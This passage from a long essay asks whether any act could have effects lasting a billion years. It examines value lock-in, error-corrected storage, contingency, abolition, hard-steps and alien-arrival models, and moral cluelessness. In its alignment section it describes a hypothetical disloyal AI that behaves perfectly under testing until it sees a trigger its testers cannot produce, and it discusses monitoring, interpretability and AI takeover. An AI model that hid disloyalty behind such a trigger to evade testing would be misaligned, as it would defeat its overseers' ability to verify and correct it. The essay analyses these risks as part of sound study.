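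Digital error correction would keep the file intact. In its simplest form, a computer stores several copies of every bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value. The paper links to a calculation by one of its authors for a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes) stored on hardware that people keep servicing and replacing. The calculation assumes one reset a day and uses the error rate of ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has a probability of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per day of flipping by accident.

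| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million bits are wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

With five copies, the majority goes wrong only if three of them flip on the same day. For any one bit, the chance of this is 10 × (1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> per day. Over 365 billion days and 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, the chance of any error is about one in 10,000.

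An earthquake or a careless deletion could destroy the whole file, so the calculation assumes copies at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day, and somebody replaces a lost copy within a day, the chance of losing all five at some point in the billion years is about 0.04%. In total, protecting one petabyte takes 25 petabytes of storage. That would be a heavy burden for a civilisation that stored all its data this way, but a trivial one if it only protected the minds of a few decision-makers.

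Together, these risks give a nullification rate of about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per year, far lower than a pivotal act needs. But the calculation treats the failures as independent. If some war or accident had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying all five sites at once, it would happen about a thousand times in a billion years. The calculation also assumes that someone will always want to replace the lost copies.

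### Acting on the values without drifting from them

A perfectly preserved file has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Finnveden and colleagues would give that work to AGIs, which could do every task the institution needs to survive. Error correction can guarantee that a computer runs an AI's program correctly, but the program has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its goals.

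Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's values might be too. That would make them harder to preserve than goals kept in a separate file that learning never changed, which would need little more than safe storage. Goals also depend on concepts that can shift. For example, an AI ordered to preserve democracy might have to decide, a hundred million years from now, who gets a vote when voters can copy themselves.

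As precautions, the institution could frequently reset AIs that do routine work to a state it has already tested, and have copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot. For difficult decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, present the arguments to each in a different order, and follow the majority.

Voting works very well against random drift. Suppose, in an invented example, that each of 21 judges has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about any case. A majority will be wrong in about 3 of every 10<sup>17</sup> cases. If the judges decide one crucial case a year, the chance of even one wrong decision in a billion years is about 3 in 100 million. But the judges are copies of one mind, so an argument that misleads one of them may mislead them all. If that happens in only one case in a million, they will make about a thousand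 wrong decisions in a billion years.

Finnveden and his co-authors offer an unattractive answer to this problem. A sufficiently fearful institution could keep its AIs away from any argument that might change their values. It could even stop all philosophy, so that an incoherent set of values survived because nobody examined it. In the extreme case, it could halt all technological and social change. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, partly because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Over longer periods, stagnation is risky because a society that gives up on new technology too early can't leave when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

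If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, institutions that keep thinking could all end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. The founders' choices would then make no lasting difference, except in institutions that refused to reflect. This is a problem for a pivotal act that would put wise and open-minded people in charge, since other equally open-minded people might have reached the same conclusions.

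### Disasters, rivals and aliens

By Ord's estimate, natural disasters alone threaten humanity too often for an effect to last a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues expect a civilisation of AIs to be much sturdier. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. AIs that run on nuclear power wouldn't need crops, and they couldn't catch biological diseases. Before the Earth became uninhabitable, they could settle a few nearby star systems, close enough together to exchange messages within a few years.

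The argument about human rivals assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically and can make as many loyal AIs as it likes. Because it doesn't depend on anybody else's labour, strikes and mutinies can't bring it down. In the most extreme version short of killing everyone else, the institution assigns an AI to watch each person.

In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people round the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. The authors expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop others from building weapons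 of mass destruction, raising a comparable army, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't yet control. They worry most about cybersecurity, because a single hack could do more damage worldwide when power is centralised.

Even a dominant institution would face limits that it couldn't remove. Usable energy will eventually run out, and physics may hold surprises over timescales that nobody has observed. The institution might also meet aliens stronger than itself. Finnveden and his co-authors think it will probably take billions of years to see another civilisation, while the economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. On Hanson's estimate, aliens could arrive around the time when a pivotal act's effects are judged, so the difference matters here, though it would hardly matter to somebody planning for the next million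 years.

The authors are confident in the steps about storage and disruption but less certain about the step about keeping AIs loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

A judge still has to allow for the chance that nobody builds such an institution. Suppose the judge accepts the 20%, gives even odds that somebody builds it, and thinks that all effects disappear otherwise. Yudkowsky's 80-point card then adds only eight points in expectation in the billionth year, even if it fully determines which values the institution preserves.

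### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill thinks people alive today could influence the distant future in other ways, some of which don't require a world government. One is to stay alive. Digital minds wouldn't age, and medicine might stop biological ageing too. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Long life may matter less for ordinary dictators. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years. Stalin's copies would make a bigger difference than his longevity, since they would replace the colleagues who might overthrow him.

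People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator whose subjects were designed to agree sincerely with the regime would not need a secret police. Values could stop changing even without a dictator. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, it may stop once people can ensure that the next generation shares their own. People might even modify themselves. A zealot might make himself unable to lose his faith whatever the evidence, and social pressure might push moderate people to do the same with their own convictions.

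Other developments would remove the shocks that have upset such plans in the past. At technological maturity, when people have invented essentially everything they ever will, no new weapon or medium could overturn the existing order. Concentrating power would remove competitors, and even if power remained divided, defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

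MacAskill thinks that whoever first settles a star system may be able to keep it indefinitely. The original division of the stars would then shape everything that followed, whether people claimed them by getting there first, bought them at auction or received them under some agreed procedure. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in minutes or hours. The division might therefore come soon after AI made industry grow explosively.

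A rule for dividing up the stars looks like one of the better candidates for a pivotal act, because it needs little upkeep once the settlers have arrived. But that depends on defence staying easier than attack at every later stage of technology. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only for a time.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could secure power in stages, without a billion-year plan at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for ten years. In that time, they make it very likely that they will keep it for another 20, and they use those 20 years to secure the next 40. If this continues, they have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return may therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

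If the first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 27 terms cover a billion years. Leaders with a 95% chance of surviving each term have a 25% chance of surviving all 27, and a 99% chance per term raises that to 76%. If every term lasts ten years, leaders with a 99% chance per term have less than a 50% chance of lasting 700 years.

The argument depends almost entirely on each term being twice as long as the last. If leaders have a 95% chance of surviving each term, their yearly risk of losing power starts at about 0.5% and must fall to about one in 13 billion by the final term, which lasts 670 million years. MacAskill gives good reasons to expect rulers to become more secure for a while, but he doesn't show that this would continue through 27 doublings, and aliens might well interrupt it near the end.

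MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance is a standard measure of uncertainty, calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the future is equally likely to score 0 or 100. Its variance falls by a third if the century's events move the chance of a score of 100 from 50% to either 79% or 21%. A single act that decided between those two cases would shift that chance by 58 percentage points, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's pivotal card than to his one-point card.

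He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction and AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement and covers everything that happens this century. Someone who accepts it has reason to think some present choices may be pivotal, but no reason yet to think this about any particular choice.

### Constant change and competition

History seems to count against any result lasting that long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan suppressed firearms almost completely while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles into a slot. The analogy shows that change can stop, but the reasons to expect that it will have to come from his list of mechanisms.

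Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), lists reasons why past rulers couldn't keep their societies from changing. Rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, governments couldn't see or control most of what went on, and natural events intervened. Many governments also wanted change because they were trying to improve things. He thinks technology could weaken all of these obstacles. For example, if digital people lived as software in a virtual environment, whoever controlled the server could program the environment to reset whenever some key feature changed.

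Karnofsky was partly answering *Will tech help totalitarians?* (Hanson 2021), which had criticised his earlier, briefer treatment of lock-in. Hanson argued that a totalitarian government has to pay to control schools and news media, plant spies among the population, and watch its own officials even more closely. Unless it is completely isolated, these expenses can make it lose to societies that don't have them.

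In an exchange with Karnofsky, Hanson accepted that lock-in could happen under a government that ruled the whole civilisation, or where defence had a large local advantage. He wanted an argument that one of these was likely, and he thought virtual environments that reset themselves were irrelevant to that. Karnofsky replied that several weaker conditions might together be enough. A few governments could coordinate, and defence might be just strong enough that rivals would rather settle empty space than fight. An environment could also reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would make control easier.

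Hanson seems right that competition is the central difficulty. Karnofsky himself considers it the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, though he gives three reasons it might end. The first country to automate science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. He is far from confident about any of this.

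If competition continues, the long run could still be predictable. Hanson expects unrestrained competition to fill the world with beings who spend nearly their whole existence working, because populations will grow until only constant work keeps them alive. Such a future would count as locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, even though nobody chose it. Most of what people do now would make no difference to it. An act could be pivotal by ending the competition or keeping it from becoming so intense.

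Hanson later objected that MacAskill relies too much on immortality. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but it "rots" as the systems around it change. This is a good objection to the view that preserving information is enough to preserve values. It has less force against Finnveden and colleagues, who share the worry and therefore add supervision, testing and a monopoly of force. Their scenario still requires one power to get far ahead of the rest, and Hanson doubts that any AI project will do so suddenly.

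Both they and Karnofsky argue that lock-in becomes likely over a long enough time, even if the chance in any one year is small, because an open society can become locked in at any time and then stays that way. But no lock-in is perfectly secure. Suppose open societies become locked in after 10,000 years on average, and locked-in ones open up again after 100 million. The world will then be locked in 99.99% of the time, but over a billion years it will go through about ten locked-in regimes, and the first has only a 0.005% chance of lasting the whole time. Claiming that the future will be locked in is therefore much weaker than claiming that a particular result will last.

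### What the argument needs from AI alignment

Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers do today. It could use AIs of roughly human ability instead of superhuman ones. Since it could ban its competitors' systems, it could use slow and expensive methods and spend as long as it liked studying how each AI thinks. The AIs wouldn't need to share the founders' values exactly. For example, an AI that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge some borderline cases if it still stopped every serious violation.

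But the institution would need to know that its AIs were loyal, and testing can't fully establish this, because some situations are easy to recognise but hard to fake. For example, a disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw the two prime factors of a particular very large number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but its testers couldn't show them to it, because nobody knows a practical way to find them. The authors suggest extra supervision whenever an AI meets something its testers couldn't have produced, along with tools for reading its internal computations. They think such tools are more likely than not to work eventually if the institution chooses its AIs partly for being easy to read.

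Finnveden and colleagues offer thin evidence for this. They cite an OpenAI team that needed a lot of work to understand one small part of a neural network in great detail. People couldn't give every part of a large network the same attention, so they hope many copies of an AGI could. The institution would then need some reason to trust those copies.

The three authors also acknowledged that nobody had solved the alignment problem and that they couldn't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. A method that made an AI loyal at the start would also have to keep it loyal as it went on learning, for far longer than anyone could test.

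None of this refutes a claim about what people could eventually build with enough time and money, but they may not have much time. In August 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thought most of the probability fell within the next two decades.

The sooner AGI arrives, the more likely people alive today are to see a lock-in, and the less time anyone will have had to solve alignment. Only an institution that already dominates the world would face the easier version of the problem. To become dominant, it would have to compete against other developers while using AIs whose loyalty it couldn't yet verify. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if it misjudged those AIs, misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world. The same techniques of storage, copying and surveillance could then keep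 those AIs' values in force.

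## Checking what would have happened without the act

An act may make no lasting difference even if its result lasts for a billion years, because somebody else might have produced the same result soon afterwards. Ord gives the example of farming. People invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever planted the first field only brought it forward. That was probably an advancement rather than a permanent speed-up of history. Scholars still disagree about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it hadn't started the way it did. Ord suggests that the phonetic alphabet, which arose only once, may be an exception.

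He sees this as a serious problem for anyone who hopes to speed up progress permanently. If such a change is possible, other people will probably make it eventually. Many people have a reason to look for an invention that helps everybody, so the most useful inventions may also be the ones that someone else would be most likely to make anyway.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to quantify this. Significance is the average value per year of the state of affairs an act brings about, and persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which the state would not have existed without the act. Multiplying the three gives the value of the act.

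Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform is worth 5 units a year and lasts a billion years, but that others would have introduced it 200 years later. Its contingency is 200 divided by a billion, and multiplying this by its yearly value and its duration gives 1,000 units. Introducing the reform early would be worth the same if it lasted longer, because the gain is still only 200 years of benefits. Similarly, a country that adopts a good constitution a century early gains only a century of benefits by doing so.

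Now suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody else would ever have introduced the reform. The expected time that depends on the act rises from 200 years to about ten million, and the value rises to about 50 million units. Nearly all of that time and value comes from the 1% chance. A judge should therefore focus more on the chance that nobody else would ever have done the same than on the most likely delay. Only this chance matters for the billion-year test, and at 1% the reform is no better than Yudkowsky's one-point card.

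The blog post *Visualizations of the significance, persistence, contingency* shows how the framework can guide a choice. Suppose other people will carry out reform A next year and an equally good reform B the year after. Carrying out A today gains one year of A, while carrying out B today gains two years of B, so B looks better. The post also raises the objection that once A is done, the others could move on to B a year early. In that case each choice gains two years in total, so what an act adds depends on what other people do with the effort it saves them.

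MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods may suit other cases. The framework doesn't provide the probability that history would have gone differently without the act, which is the hardest number to estimate.

### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against the slave trade. Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, and its navy spent decades suppressing the trade of other nations. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable and that activists, writers and enslaved rebels brought it about.

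Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, traces the dispute to Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies had become less profitable and because free-market ideas spread after American independence. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The claim about ideas has lasted better, and historians have kept asking whether the campaigners only hastened the end of a doomed institution.

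MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who thinks the American Revolution made the abolition campaign possible. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so slavery, which both sides had tolerated, became a political weapon. Brown is less settled on how likely abolition was. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, though he added that nobody can prove or disprove this. In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he still denies that abolition was inevitable but stops short of calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force.

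A lasting campaign to ban slavery started only once, which the summary of the 80,000 Hours episode treats as a big clue. If farming's five origins suggest that it was coming anyway, abolition's single origin suggests luck. But British power spread abolition so widely after 1815 that nobody can tell which countries would have abolished slavery on their own. The earlier record is better evidence, because Greece, Rome, the Islamic world, Korea and China all practised slavery for centuries, and doubts about it never grew into an enduring movement. Even this doesn't show what would have happened after 1780, when conditions were changing. Brown himself thinks that Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding without a revolution, and that Britain might still have had a movement, though a different one, if its leading organiser, Thomas Clarkson, had died of smallpox at six.

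For the billion-year test, delaying abolition by a century or so would not matter in itself, but it would matter if values became locked in before abolition arrived. Suppose lock-in happens in 2100, and that without the campaign there was a 5% chance that slavery would still have been widespread by then. The campaign would then have had a 5% chance of changing the long run, through an event that none of the campaigners could have foreseen.

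### Who would replace humanity

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that even preventing human extinction faces this problem, because others might eventually do what humans would have done. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it is more than 50% likely that another species would evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%.

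If both figures are exactly 50%, our region has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of staying empty after human extinction and a 75% chance of having some other civilisation. If that civilisation would be just as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears, because it would most likely change only who lives here.

The result depends heavily on how good the replacements would be. If a human future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and a replacement *k*, preventing extinction gains 1 − 0.75*k*. AI takeover is different because the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. If that were certain, preventing the takeover would gain 1 − *k*.

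| Value of the replacement, *k* | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

These figures cover only the long run, so they leave out the deaths of people alive today, which would be terrible in every row. In the extinction case, a replacement only a third better than humanity would cancel the gain. Someone who thinks humans are likely to waste most of their potential can't easily dismiss that possibility.

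The whole long-run gain from preventing AI takeover depends on *k*. There would be a civilisation either way, so it isn't enough to believe that having one is better than having none. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers will expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. But he sees no strong reason to think people can judge this if they can't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better long-run future. Anyone who calls preventing AI takeover a pivotal act therefore has to defend a view about how good an AI civilisation would be compared with a human one.

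The value of preventing a disaster also depends on what would survive it. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave many other species that could replace them. If a disaster killed all life on Earth, only aliens could replace humans, and the chance that nothing would do so would be 50% instead of 25%. If any replacements would be as good as humans, preventing the second disaster is worth twice as much.

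### How hard it is to evolve a civilisation

MacAskill's percentages are guesses, and the main evidence about them comes from how long humans took to appear. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the Earth was about 5 billion years old when humans arrived, roughly half the Sun's 10-billion-year lifespan. The pace of evolution and the lifespan of the Sun seemed unrelated to him. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long, the match would be a strange coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. On nearly every planet, the star burns out before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

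He explained the delay by "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If a planet needs *n* of them, its chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. On planets that succeed, each hard step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and the average time left after the last step is also *T*/(*n* + 1).

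Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use this to count the steps. They take the Earth's window for complex life to be 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4.9, and subtracting one gives an *n* of about 3.9. Life seems to have appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, and using that figure in place of the 1.1 billion gives an *n* of 12.5. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six. The first two estimates differ by a factor of about three, so the count doesn't deserve much confidence.

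If only humans died out, life, complex cells and animals would still exist, and evolution would have to repeat only the last step, to human-like intelligence. Suppose that step was hard, with less than an even chance of happening in the Earth's whole habitable life of about 5.6 billion years. With a constant chance per year, it would have less than a 12% chance of happening in another billion. MacAskill's figure of more than 50% therefore depends on the last step not being hard.

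In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) survey lists of hard steps, all of which include the origin of humans. They argue that the origin of humans may not have been a hard step, and that there may be no hard steps at all. When a step happened only once, biologists usually infer that it was improbable, but Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first lineage to make the step may have taken over the available resources or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could follow. Or several lineages may have made the step, and all but one died out without leaving recognisable traces.

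Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to a lack of oxygen in the air earlier in the Earth's history. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long-term, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, but they show that he was too quick to rule out a delay with an ordinary cause.

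Their evidence on intelligence gives MacAskill some support. Crows and octopuses use tools, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. Humans may also have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, in which case removing humans would reopen the niche. But Neanderthals were close relatives of humans, so they are weak evidence of what other mammals could become. Tool use has evolved many times, but only one species is known to have built an industrial civilisation. Mills and colleagues point out, however, that the traces of a very old one might be hard to recognise. Estimates of 50% and 15% both seem defensible.

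### When aliens would arrive

Hanson and colleagues start from another puzzle about timing, which is that humanity looks surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars.

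"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that other civilisations set a deadline for species like ours to appear. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Once grabby civilisations fill the universe, no new species can find itself surrounded by empty space, so humans must be early. The paper estimates the number of hard steps from the Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear from today's date. Since we see none of them in the sky, it concludes that they must expand very fast. Territories that grew slowly would look enormous from here, whereas a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would overrun us soon after we could first see it.

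On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Someone who fully accepted the model would put the chance of aliens eventually settling our region at close to 100%, compared with MacAskill's 50%.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the model. It takes its power law from the hard steps that Mills and colleagues question, and humanity looks much less early if there are few such steps and small stars are poorly suited to life. The model also treats the empty sky as evidence, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding if spreading machines leave only faint traces. Hanson and colleagues also allow for faint traces, in which case they expect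 slower expansion.

The other common way to estimate the number of aliens is the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of suitable planets by the fractions that develop life, intelligence and technology, and by how long technological life lasts. Anders Sandberg and colleagues have stressed how uncertain these factors are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life starts easily and our galaxy holds 1,000 other civilisations, and a 90% chance that it holds none. The average is 100 other civilisations, even though there is a 90% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

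This uncertainty also affects MacAskill's multiplication. Another species will probably replace humans on Earth, and aliens will probably be common, if intelligence evolves easily, but both replacements are unlikely if it doesn't. Suppose each replacement has a 90% chance in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard one, and a judge thinks the two cases equally likely. Each replacement then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that neither happens is the average of 1% and 81%, or 41%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25%, which is right only if the 50% for aliens already takes into account that a failure to rebuild on Earth would be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

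The billion-year test further raises the chance of emptiness in the billionth year, because aliens who arrive later don't count. On MacAskill's original figures, if half of the alien arrivals come too late, the chance rises from 25% to 37.5%. Preventing extinction can therefore still be pivotal even if replacements would be as good as humans, but a judge should discount that claim by more than half.

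Better evidence may come from telescopes. Mills and colleagues predict that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of even simple life should be rare.

### Looking for precedents

The best answer to the challenge to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years is probably the evolution of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis in the ancestors of cyanobacteria, at least 2.2 billion years ago. It changed the atmosphere irreversibly, and without it there would be no animals.

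It is much less certain that the outcome depended on cyanobacteria. Other microbes might have evolved the same chemistry if cyanobacteria had not outcompeted them first. A later start might still have left enough time for humans, who appeared with about a billion years to spare. But if the later steps were hard, a delay would have permanently lowered the chance of humans evolving. Three steps remained 2.4 billion years ago (complex cells, animals and humans), with about 3.4 billion years to complete them before the expected end of the biosphere. Losing half a billion of those years would have cut the chance of completing all three by 38%. Bringing an event forward can therefore change the long-run outcome if there is a deadline and success before it is unlikely.

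Complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants, most likely began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe. All living complex cells share a common ancestor, which makes the event look like a fluke. But some of the oldest fossils assigned to this group may instead belong to lineages that began with separate mergers and died out.

An event can look unique because only one lineage from it survives. More than a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a cyanobacterium and kept it as an organ for photosynthesis. Over 500,000 species of land plants descend from that cell, and biologists long treated the event as unique. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different cyanobacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. If the three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody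 would have recognised a second origin.

These events may well have made a large difference a billion years later, so they are reasonable examples of astronomically significant events. None of them was a pivotal act, because no microbe chose to change the atmosphere or could have known what would follow. The critic who issued the challenge partly allowed for this by mentioning "pivotal events" as an alternative. The events show that small beginnings can have effects on this timescale, but not that anyone can produce such effects on purpose.

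A list of deliberate acts would have to be empty, because humans have existed for only about 300,000 years, or 0.01% of the three billion years, and no human act is close to a billion years old. This strengthens the reply that the lack of precedents is weak evidence about AGI. But that reply can't support any particular claim about AGI, since many people may be ready to do the same thing in a new situation too.

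The first cyanobacteria may have kept out rivals that would otherwise have succeeded, and the first developer of AGI might do the same. In that case, someone else would probably have built AGI anyway, so the act mainly determines who builds it first. Anyone who calls that act pivotal needs evidence that the next developer would have used AGI much worse.

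## Judging whether the long-run effect is good or bad

An act can have an effect that lasts a billion years and that nobody else would have produced, and still make the future worse. People may doubt that anyone can improve the far future because they think nobody has the power to change it much, which Tarsney calls the control challenge. Or they may think people could change it but can't tell which changes would be improvements, which Tarsney calls the epistemic challenge.

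Tarsney thinks the epistemic challenge is the serious one. He imagines someone with only an ordinary person's strength and resources who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action. That person could write a book telling key people and institutions how to put civilisation on a good course. The book could include new mathematical theorems and surprising predictions that come true, to convince them. Tarsney finds it hard to believe that no such book would improve the far future. So if ordinary people can't improve it, the reason is that they don't know enough.

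This seems right, but it doesn't make any particular claim more credible, since anyone judging one has to rely on what people know now. Tarsney assumes in his models that the state people aim for is better than its opposite, and anyone who calls an act pivotal has to defend that assumption.

### Consequences that spread without limit

The priest Max Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses the story to show how a good deed can have terrible consequences. If the story is true, those consequences also depended on Kühberger's parents meeting, and on everything that led them to meet.

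In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of spreading consequence to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument. Many acts affect who will be born. Even holding up a stranger for a few seconds can change which child the stranger later conceives, and that child will affect others in turn. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a "drop in the ocean". If consequentialism were true, nobody could tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But everyone can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

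Someone who accepts this conclusion can still condemn murder because it violates a person's rights. But they can't defend a claim that an act is pivotal in the same way, because that claim is only about consequences.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) considers two ways to play down an act's unforeseen consequences. One is to say that they fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves finds this implausible because the number of people who owe their existence to an act will grow with each generation. The other is to say that the good and bad consequences cancel out, but they almost never do. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one point, the total will on average be about 80 points away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800.

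But the expected effects can cancel even though the actual ones don't. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, and so might leaving her to cross alone. Nobody has any reason to think either is more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the possible dictator adds nothing to the difference in expected value, which then depends only on the help itself. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

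Greaves's argument needs some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle contradicts itself. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be correct, since the statistics of medical trials depend on one. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning can't do without it. Joanna Burch-Brown replies to Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that statistical theory gives good reason to expect better consequences from certain patterns of action.

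These replies may be enough to justify helping old ladies, but they do little to justify a pivotal act. If the act's unforeseen effects cancel out, they add nothing to its expected value, so anyone who calls the act pivotal still has to give a reason to expect a large long-run benefit.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks cases of complex cluelessness are more troubling. In these cases, people have some reasons to think one act will have systematically better unforeseen consequences, other reasons to think its alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or it may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. A larger population might damage the environment, or it might produce more inventions. These arguments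 aren't symmetrical, so people can't simply assume they cancel out.

The reasons for expecting a pivotal act to have good effects usually have little in common with the reasons for expecting it to have bad ones. For example, a world government might prevent a final war, or it might become a permanent tyranny.

Philosophers disagree about how much cluelessness matters. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves points out that everyday choices, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine, have the same structure, and that most people just use their judgement. She wonders whether donors who feel paralysed are making too much of the problem. But someone who regrets giving up caffeine can start again, whereas a pivotal act may leave nobody able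 to reverse it.

### When a probability is a range

Greaves explores the idea that, in complex cases, the evidence doesn't support any single probability. A reasonable person might then hold a whole range of them. Suppose that an act's chance of helping lies anywhere from 45% to 55%, and that it does as much harm if it fails as it does good if it succeeds. If the chance of helping is *p* and the gain or loss is *G*, the expected value is

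*pG* − (1 − *p*)*G* = (2*p* − 1)*G*.

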